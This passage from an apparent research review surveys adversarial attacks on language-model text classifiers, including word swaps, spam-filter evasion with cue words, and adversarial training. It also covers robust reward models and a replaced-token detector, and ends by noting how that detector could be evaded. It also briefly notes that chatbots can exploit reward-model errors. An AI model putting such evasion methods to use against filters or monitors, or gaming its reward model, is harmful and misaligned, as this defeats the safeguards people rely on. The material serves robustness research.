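Larger models may have gained little robustness on spam because the task left them little to learn, but results from a third task, WordLength, contradict this explanation. Accuracy on unattacked spam e-mails was at least 98.0% for the smallest Pythia model and 99.0% for the largest, while on IMDB it rose from 86.1% to 95.5%. In WordLength, where the model must decide which of two words is longer, accuracy also rose, from 87.6% to 96.0%, yet larger models were no harder to attack.

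The attack in this study leaves the original text intact, so changed labels are less of a concern than in the word-swap studies. Howe and colleagues also checked a random sample of attacked texts by hand.

The attack had only two rounds on WordLength and two other tasks, so success rates on those three can't be ranked against the rates on spam and IMDB. Attack strength varied between tasks to keep the rates away from 0% and 100%. This makes trends within a task easier to see, but it makes differences between tasks meaningless.

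### Text length and the number of possible swaps

A longer text has more words to replace, so it gives an attack more chances. A simple model shows how much this could matter. If an attack may make one swap, has *N* permitted swaps to choose from, and each would succeed independently with probability *p*, then

chance that at least one swap succeeds = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With *p* = 0.001 and five permitted replacements per word, the results are:

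| Replaceable words | Permitted swaps | Expected success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 20 | 100 | 9.5% |
| 80 | 400 | 33.0% |
| 400 | 2,000 | 86.5% |

A difference in text length alone could therefore produce success rates of 2% and 33%, even if the classifier were equally sensitive to each swap in both tasks. Permitting fewer replacements per word would have the same effect as using shorter texts, because only the total number of permitted swaps matters in this model.

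The strict attack by Morris and colleagues provides a rough test of the model. It succeeded on 10.6% of MR texts, which average about 21 words. If the number of permitted swaps grows in proportion to length, the model predicts success rates of 51% for Yelp, at 133 words, and 71% for IMDB, at 234 words. The actual rates were 5.3% for Yelp and 13.9% for IMDB. The attack could also make several swaps per text, which should have helped it more on the longer reviews.

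The assumption of independence fails partly because swaps in the same text share a context. If the classifier assigns one label a much higher probability than the others, nearly every swap fails, and if the top two labels are almost tied, many succeed. Suppose 2% of texts are close to the boundary between two labels, where each swap succeeds with probability 0.05, and no swap works on the other 98%. The average probability per swap is still 0.001. With 20 swaps, the expected success rate is 1.3%, and with 400 swaps it is only 2.0%, because extra swaps can't change the classifier's label for the other 98%.

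Success can also become less likely as texts get longer. Replacing *dull* in a six-word review may remove all the evidence for its label, but in a 200-word review, other complaints remain. Two swaps can also succeed together when neither works alone, but the model does not include this effect.

Howe and colleagues' results also suggest that some texts are much harder to attack than others. One of their attacks, RandomToken, appends ten new random tokens at each attempt, so attempts on the same text are independent. If all texts were equally easy to attack, the share still correctly classified would shrink by the same factor with each attempt. An attack that fooled the model on half the texts would then fool it on 99.9% with ten times as many attempts.

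Straight lines were fitted to the logarithm of the odds of success against the logarithm of the computation spent on the attack. With a slope of 1, ten times the computation multiplies the odds by ten, which raises a 50% success rate to only 91%. The measured slopes vary between models and tasks, and the straight line is an approximation, but a mixture of easy and hard texts would produce such slow improvement.

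Having more words to change doesn't always help an attack within a single task either. In Guo and colleagues' black-box comparison on matched MNLI pairs, TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy from 84.6% to 9.6% and 25.3%. The first result appears to be for attacks on the hypothesis and the second for attacks on the premise, which would make the success rates 88.7% and 70.1%, respectively. Premises are usually longer than hypotheses, so the attack would then have done worse on the sentence with more words to change.

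### Budgets based on length

A budget set as a percentage of words allows more swaps in longer texts. At 10%, an average IMDB review can have 23. This may make long texts easier to attack, depending on how the classifier combines evidence. If it averages a score over all the words, changing 10% of them can shift the average by about the same amount in a short text as in a long one. If a few phrases determine its answer, 23 swaps may be far more than are needed to change that answer.

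A fixed number of swaps favours attacks on short texts. The genetic attack by Singh and colleagues starts from candidates with up to five replaced words, regardless of the text's length. Five words are about a quarter of an average MR text but only about 2% of an average IMDB review.

None of the comparisons above varied only the type of budget, so its contribution to the differences between tasks is unknown. Running the same attack twice, once with a limit on the number of tokens swapped and once with a limit on the percentage, would measure it.

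### Other possible causes

The other common explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from comparing tasks that differ in several ways at once.

Success rates may differ between tasks partly because of the victim classifier's margin, which is the lead of the correct label's score over the next highest. If a typical swap reduces the lead by 1, a text with a margin of 4 needs about four swaps. Tasks with larger margins should therefore be harder to attack when few swaps are allowed. Accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring the margin, because a classifier can have a small margin on texts that it consistently gets right. The largest T5 model was more accurate on SST-2 than on AG News (96.6% against 92.1%), yet the attack succeeded far more often on SST-2. Reporting the margins on the original texts would allow a direct test of this explanation.

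The evidence on whether the number of labels affects success rates is mixed. Yang and colleagues found that T5 was more stable on tasks with more than two labels, while OPT and Llama were generally less stable on them. GBDA's success rates show no clear trend as the number of labels rises from two to 14. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the number of labels because the tasks with more labels are also topic classification tasks.

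For a fixed classifier and a fixed set of changed texts, extra labels can't reduce the number of successes. If an attack changes AG News answers from World to Business, merging those two labels afterwards would remove these successes and add no new ones. T5's low rates on topic tasks therefore need another explanation, such as differences in the texts or in what the classifier learned during training.

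Success rates may differ because some labels depend on more of the text than others. Replacing one adjective can reverse the sentiment of a short review, while the topic of a news item usually depends on many words. T5's results fit this explanation, since its success rates are much lower on the two topic tasks than on sentiment. The results for OPT, Llama and GBDA don't fit it. The explanation may account for changes in the true label better than for raw success rates, because an accidental cue can determine a classifier's output even when dozens of other words support the correct label.

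Wallace and colleagues showed in experiments on SNLI that adding accidental cues can change a classifier's answer. It is less clear how much these cues contribute to the differences between tasks, because that depends on how many cues each dataset contains and how strongly each classifier relies on them.

Spam collections are likely to contain many words that indicate one class. The legitimate messages in the Enron collection come from one company's staff, so the company's names and business terms can mark an e-mail as legitimate. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, looked for such words with a simple classifier based on word frequencies. They used gradients to adjust the frequencies of spam e-mails until the classifier labelled them legitimate. They then kept the words whose frequencies had changed most and that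 occurred only in legitimate e-mails.

Adding these words, or sentences containing them, to spam e-mails helped the e-mails get past filters based on GPT-2 and BERT. The e-mails were still spam, so the added words didn't change the true label.

The filters read at most 32 tokens of each message. A 20-token sentence added at the start would leave room for only 12 tokens of the original e-mail, so the attack could succeed by pushing the evidence of spam past the limit. Adding neutral sentences of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from the cue words.

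## What do invalid examples do to training and to robustness estimates?

Attacks also supply training data. In adversarial training, a classifier learns from changed texts as well as ordinary ones, so that the same changes no longer fool it. For a single text, the procedure is:

1. Take a training text and its label, such as "This was a good movie" and "positive".
2. Attack the current classifier to get a changed text.
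3. Give the changed text the original's label.
4. Adjust the classifier's parameters to lower its loss on both texts.

Step 3 copies the original label instead of asking a person for a new one, so the label is right only if it still fits the text after the swap. If the attack replaces *good* with *bad*, step 4 trains the classifier to label "This was a bad movie" as "positive".

The simple classifier from the worked example, which adds up one number per word, shows how this happens. It gives "This was a bad movie" a score of −1.0 and correctly classifies it as negative. If the sentence is labeled "positive" in training, the slope of the loss at that score is −0.73, so a training step of size 0.5 raises each word's number by 0.37. *Bad* moves from −1.2 to −0.83, the sentence's score rises to 0.83, and the classifier now classifies the review as positive.

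Correctly labeled reviews counteract the invalid examples. Suppose the training data contain 100 copies of "This was a good movie" labeled positive and 100 copies of "This was a bad movie" labeled negative. If the attack swaps *good* and *bad* in copies of all 200 and adds them with their original labels, each sentence appears 100 times with each label. The loss is then lowest when the classifier gives both sentences a 50% probability of being positive, which means ignoring the only word that differs between them. If the attack adds only 20 swapped copies in each direction, the best probability of "positive" for the *bad* sentence is 20/120, or 17%, so the classifier still labels it correctly but with less confidence.

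### How the two errors hide each other

Invalid examples also distort robustness estimates. Suppose a sentiment classifier labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly, and an attack changes its answer on 600 of those 900, reducing accuracy to 30%. If the attack also changed the true label of 200 of the 600 reviews, the test counts 200 correct answers as errors. With a perfect label check, the attack might find valid examples for all, some or none of those 200 reviews, so accuracy would be between 30% and 50%.

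Suppose adversarial training teaches the classifier to keep its old answer on those 200 changed reviews. The measured accuracy rises to 50%, but the classifier is now wrong on 200 texts it used to get right. Training caused these errors by copying the original labels to the changed reviews, and the test counts them as correct because it copies the same labels.

### Training on misspellings

Character edits carry less of this risk because readers can usually recover the original word. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their news classifier on HotFlip's character flips, generating new altered texts throughout training. To save time, they left out insertions and deletions and used a single gradient to choose all the flips in a text.

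The comparison includes two alternatives. One flips random characters without using the gradient, and the other adds noise to the character embeddings in a harmful direction, which produces no real text. The last column in the table is calculated from the other two columns.

| Training | Error on unaltered items | Attack success rate | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% | 1.7% |
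| With random character edits | 8.60% | 95.63% | 4.0% |
| With noise in the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% | 11.6% |
| With HotFlip flips | 7.65% | 69.32% | 28.3% |

Training on random edits barely helped, probably because they seldom hit the characters that matter most to the classifier. HotFlip training produced the highest accuracy on unaltered items and the most resistance to the attack, although the accuracy gain was about 47 of 7,600 items and could vary between training runs. The attack still succeeded on more than two-thirds of the items. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute its continued success mainly to the test attack's beam search, which finds better combinations of flips than the quick method used in training.

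In their reader test, people labeled changed and unaltered items with nearly the same accuracy, which suggests the copied labels were mostly right. However, they flipped 20% of the characters in each training text, twice the limit in their main attack experiment. A 200-character text would have 40 wrong characters, so some texts may have been hard to read. The classifier's lower error on unaltered items after training suggests this did no serious harm.

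### Training on word swaps

The results for word swaps conflict. Morris and colleagues generated 7,382 examples from the 9,595 training reviews in MR using TextFooler, which has loose constraints, and 825 using TFAdjusted, their stricter version. They added each set separately to the original data and trained BERT on the combined data for ten epochs (passes through the data), using five random seeds for each.

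Training on TextFooler's examples lowered test accuracy, and training on TFAdjusted's raised it slightly, but neither effect was large. When Morris and colleagues attacked the resulting classifiers on 1,000 test reviews, they found no significant change in robustness from either set.

Some of TextFooler's edits to MR reviews would make bad training examples. In one favourable review, it changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals", and in another it changed a "powerful" story to a "pompous" one. Training a classifier on these edited reviews with the label "positive" teaches it to discount criticism.

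Wrong labels may not be the main cause of the lower accuracy, though. The reader study of short reviews implied that about 96% of TextFooler's successes kept their label, so awkward wording could matter as much. The amount of added text also differed, with TextFooler's examples making up 43% of the enlarged training set and TFAdjusted's only 8%. Training on 825 randomly chosen TextFooler examples would separate the effect of the examples' quality from the effect of their quantity.

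Other researchers found gains. According to Morris and colleagues, the original TextFooler paper reported better robustness after training, while the original GeneticAttack paper reported no effect. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues trained DistilBERT for one epoch on ordinary texts and four on changed texts. They compared TextFooler with DeepWordBug, which misspells influential words. The table shows accuracy on unaltered texts and under two word-swap attacks. Rotten Tomatoes is another name for MR, and Tweet Offensive is a collection of tweets labeled offensive or not.

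| Dataset | Training | Unaltered | TextFooler | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | Ordinary | 83.7% | 5.5% | 12.2% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | DeepWordBug | 83.4% | 9.3% | 19.6% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | TextFooler | 80.5% | 17.7% | 27.5% |
| Tweet Offensive | Ordinary | 81.0% | 11.6% | 18.5% |
| Tweet Offensive | DeepWordBug | 77.1% | 19.2% | 28.0% |
| Tweet Offensive | TextFooler | 78.5% | 43.2% | 45.0% |
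| AG News | Ordinary | 89.6% | 16.1% | 32.4% |
| AG News | DeepWordBug | 89.8% | 17.3% | 39.9% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 89.9% | 26.1% | 45.7% |

Training on TextFooler's word swaps also helped against PWWS, which chooses its synonyms differently. Misspellings are the edits that best preserve the label, but training on them helped less against word swaps, which are the most likely to change it. Extending the misspelling training to 20 epochs didn't close the gap.

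Training on TextFooler's examples lowered accuracy on unaltered Rotten Tomatoes reviews by 3.2 percentage points, or about 34 of 1,066 reviews, though Dyrmishi and colleagues call the effect on unaltered texts negligible. They also treat TextFooler's examples as realistic because the attack uses synonyms, but Morris and colleagues' ratings contradict this. A spelling and grammar checker supported the classification by filtering out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's examples and 7.3% of TextFooler's, but it can't detect whether a review's sentiment has changed. Part of the measured gain in robustness may therefore come from classifiers that learned to ignore real changes in sentiment. If most of TextFooler's examples keep their label, that part should be small.

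### Why the studies disagree

One possible cause is chance. Morris and colleagues saw robustness vary considerably between random seeds, and even between epochs of the same training run. They suggest that the TextFooler paper may have trained one model on each dataset and happened to get a more robust one with the added examples. Chance is a weaker explanation for Dyrmishi and colleagues' results. Their table also gives a single figure per model, but all six comparisons between TextFooler training and ordinary training differ in the same direction.

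The studies also differ in when the attack runs. Morris and colleagues generated their examples once, against a finished classifier. A new classifier trained on that fixed set can develop other weaknesses that the set doesn't cover as it learns to handle those texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues generated new examples in every epoch, and Ebrahimi and colleagues also did so throughout training, so the attacks targeted the classifier as it changed.

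Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021) say in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* that earlier work trained on limited sets of pre-generated examples because the attacks were too slow to run during training. Their attack processes many texts at once. It picks the word with the largest gradient, uses BERT to suggest replacements, and chooses the one that moves the text's internal vector furthest in the harmful direction. They report that training on these examples improves robustness, and that first training without labels improves it further.

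That preliminary stage trains BERT to give an original text and its changed version similar vectors. It uses no labels, but invalid examples still harm training. If the pair is "a good movie" and "a bad movie", BERT learns to give opposite reviews similar vectors. The attack requires a word similarity of at least 0.5, the threshold that Morris and colleagues found too low in TextFooler.

The timing of the attack is the more plausible explanation, but the experiments also differ in the model, the number of epochs and the share of changed texts. Training the same classifier once on fixed examples and once on fresh ones, with several seeds for each, would show how much the timing matters.

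### Too sensitive or too invariant

Adversarial training is meant to stop a classifier from changing its answer when the true label hasn't changed, a fault that Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call excessive sensitivity. Their paper, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed with image classifiers that this training can cause the opposite fault, excessive invariance, in which the classifier keeps its answer even though the true label has changed. GradObstinate searches for this second fault, also called obstinacy, in language models.

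Their argument applies to any budget that measures the size of a change but ignores the label. Suppose one swap, *good* to *bad*, reverses a review, while a harmless rewording takes three swaps. A classifier trained to keep its answer under every change of up to three swaps will handle the rewording correctly but get the reversed review wrong. If the training covers no swaps, the classifier may misclassify the rewording. Any limit on the number of swaps therefore leaves at least one of these errors possible.

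A better distance measure would place every label-preserving change closer to the original than any label-changing one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had it could label a new input perfectly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

They tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They tried to turn one digit into another using changes small enough that defenses are supposed to withstand them, then asked 40 people to label the results. At the larger of two limits on how much each pixel could change, an automated method changed the digit people saw in 37% of images, and editing by hand did so in 88%.

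An undefended classifier agreed with people on 51% of the automatically altered images that people read as a new digit. Five defended classifiers agreed on only 8% to 27% of them, although some were not designed to withstand changes of this size or type. In a separate series of classifiers, training against larger changes reduced agreement with people.

One defense came with a valid mathematical proof that the classifier would keep giving at least 87% of test images their original label under any change within the limit. However, the guarantee also covered changes that should have altered the label. On 100 automatically altered images, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time, but it matched the label people gave the altered image only 63% of the time. On 50 images altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time.

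These results come from simple images, so the percentages can't be applied to text. The same effect can occur whenever a permitted edit changes the correct label, and in text a single swap can do that. Antonym swaps like those of Chen and colleagues can test for the effect, because a classifier that keeps its answer on more of them after adversarial training has become less sensitive to changes in meaning.

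Tramèr and colleagues reduced the problem by also training on slightly rotated and shifted digits, which people still read the same way. But classifiers trained against large changes still did worse on the altered images than the undefended classifier.

### Having people label the changed texts

Researchers can avoid wrong labels by asking people for new ones. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, did this for a classifier that takes a short story excerpt and a proposed next sentence, and predicts whether the sentence introduces an injury. The classifier was meant to block such sentences from a story-writing model. An attack had to produce a sentence that introduced an injury but that the classifier labeled safe.

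Paid contractors carried out the attacks with an editing tool that highlighted the tokens with the largest gradients to help them choose where to edit. When a contractor clicked on a highlighted token, the tool listed replacements from a masked language model, ranked by how much each one actually lowered the classifier's injury score. Contractors could also type their own changes, and could submit a text once its score fell below 0.05.

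Human labelers then judged each submission, and the classifier trained on their labels. The labelers marked only 62% of the 4,904 training texts made with the tool as containing an injury. Had Ziegler and colleagues assumed every submission was a successful attack, up to 38% of these texts, or about 1,860, could have entered the training data with the wrong label. Correctly labeled, the harmless texts were also useful as examples of text that deserved a low score.

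For the final test, two people labeled each text and a third person settled disagreements. The main measure was the average time contractors needed to find a confirmed failure, so invalid examples didn't count as successes. Adversarial training raised this time from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

At the thresholds chosen for use, the classifier wrongly rejected 25.5% of harmless sentences before adversarial training and 24.5% afterwards, so its improvement didn't come from blocking more of them. It missed 2 of 2,447 ordinary sentences with injuries both times, so a test without attacks would have shown no improvement.

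The remaining failures were often borderline, such as a sentence that only implied that a character had died earlier. Ziegler and colleagues found more blatant failures when they used the tool themselves, so the contractors' methods partly explain the longer search times. Checking labels kept errors out of the training data, but the classifier still wasn't trained on attacks that nobody had thought of.

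### Penalising only increases in score

A model that scores texts can learn from a weaker assumption than "the label stays the same". *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trains retrievers, rerankers and reward models to avoid giving a damaged text a higher score than the original. For each training text, it makes a changed version with one round of HotFlip swaps and adds this penalty to the loss:

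penalty = *w* × max(score of changed text − score of original, 0)²

The weight *w* sets the strength of the training. If the original scores 2.0 and the changed text scores 2.5, the penalty is 0.25 × *w*. If the changed text scores 1.0, there is no penalty. A reward model can therefore give an answer a lower score when a swap makes it worse. Ordinary adversarial training, which copies the original's label, would discourage this. The method assumes that swaps never improve the text, which is wrong when, for example, a swap corrects a wrong number.

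The table shows how often HotFlip attacks succeeded after training, with the average number of search steps in brackets. Combined training uses HotFlip swaps along with simple edits such as misspellings, noise in the embeddings, and inserted sentences.

| Model | Ordinary training | HotFlip training | Combined training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 100% (16) | 100% (18) | 100% (24) |
| Reranker | 97.9% (62) | 88.3% (178) | 94.5% (151) |
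| Reward model | 95.3% (94) | 68.3% (258) | 64.7% (272) |

HotFlip training made the reward model much harder to attack but barely affected the retriever. The reward model's average accuracy on tests of human preferences went from 63.3% to 63.2%. Attacks could run for up to 512 steps, so the longer searches they needed after training are progress even where most attacks still succeeded.

The protection from HotFlip training transferred poorly to swaps suggested by a masked language model. These still succeeded against the reward model 97.0% of the time, down from 99.3% before the training, though they needed 76 steps instead of 49. Some of these successes may be invalid, because a plausible replacement could make the rejected answer better than the preferred one.

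The combined training was also useful because a chatbot can learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model used to train it. In comparisons judged by another language model, chatbots trained with the more robust reward models won 46% to 47% of the time and lost 39% to 43%, with the rest tied. The training combined several methods, so this advantage can't be credited to the HotFlip swaps alone.

### Detecting replaced tokens

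A detector tries to catch altered texts without retraining the classifier. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use a part of the language model ELECTRA that learned to spot tokens that another model had replaced. Their detector works in four steps:

1. ELECTRA estimates the probability that each token is a replacement.
2. The detector hides the five most suspicious tokens.
3. It runs the victim classifier on the text before and after hiding them, and squares the change in the probability of the original answer.
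4. It flags the text if the result is above a threshold, normally 0.09.

If the victim's probability for "negative" falls from 0.90 to 0.40, the squared change is 0.25 and the detector flags the review. If it falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the squared change is 0.01 and the review passes. The detector doesn't need altered texts for training or access to the victim's gradients.

Zhu and colleagues tested the detector on AG News, IMDB and Yelp against four attacks: TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TFAdjusted. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random altered text higher than a random unaltered one, was between 96.5% and 98.9%. In 11 of 12 tests, it beat the other detectors, including one that hides the tokens with the largest gradients. Those tokens often carry the meaning of unaltered texts, so hiding them changes the victim classifier's prediction and causes false alarms.

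At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of unaltered texts, the detector caught 96.3% to 100% of altered ones. The detector may still be impractical where attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 texts are altered, it would catch about 98 of them and raise 990 false alarms, so only 9% of the flagged texts would be attacks.

The detector looks for replaced words and doesn't check whether the classifier's answer is wrong. When an attack changes *good* to *bad* and the classifier correctly changes its answer, flagging the text still counts as a successful detection. The detection rates therefore include invalid examples, as raw attack success rates do.

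None of the four attacks chooses replacements by gradient, and none was designed to evade this detector. An attacker could use the publicly available ELECTRA as a constraint, rejecting any swap it flags.
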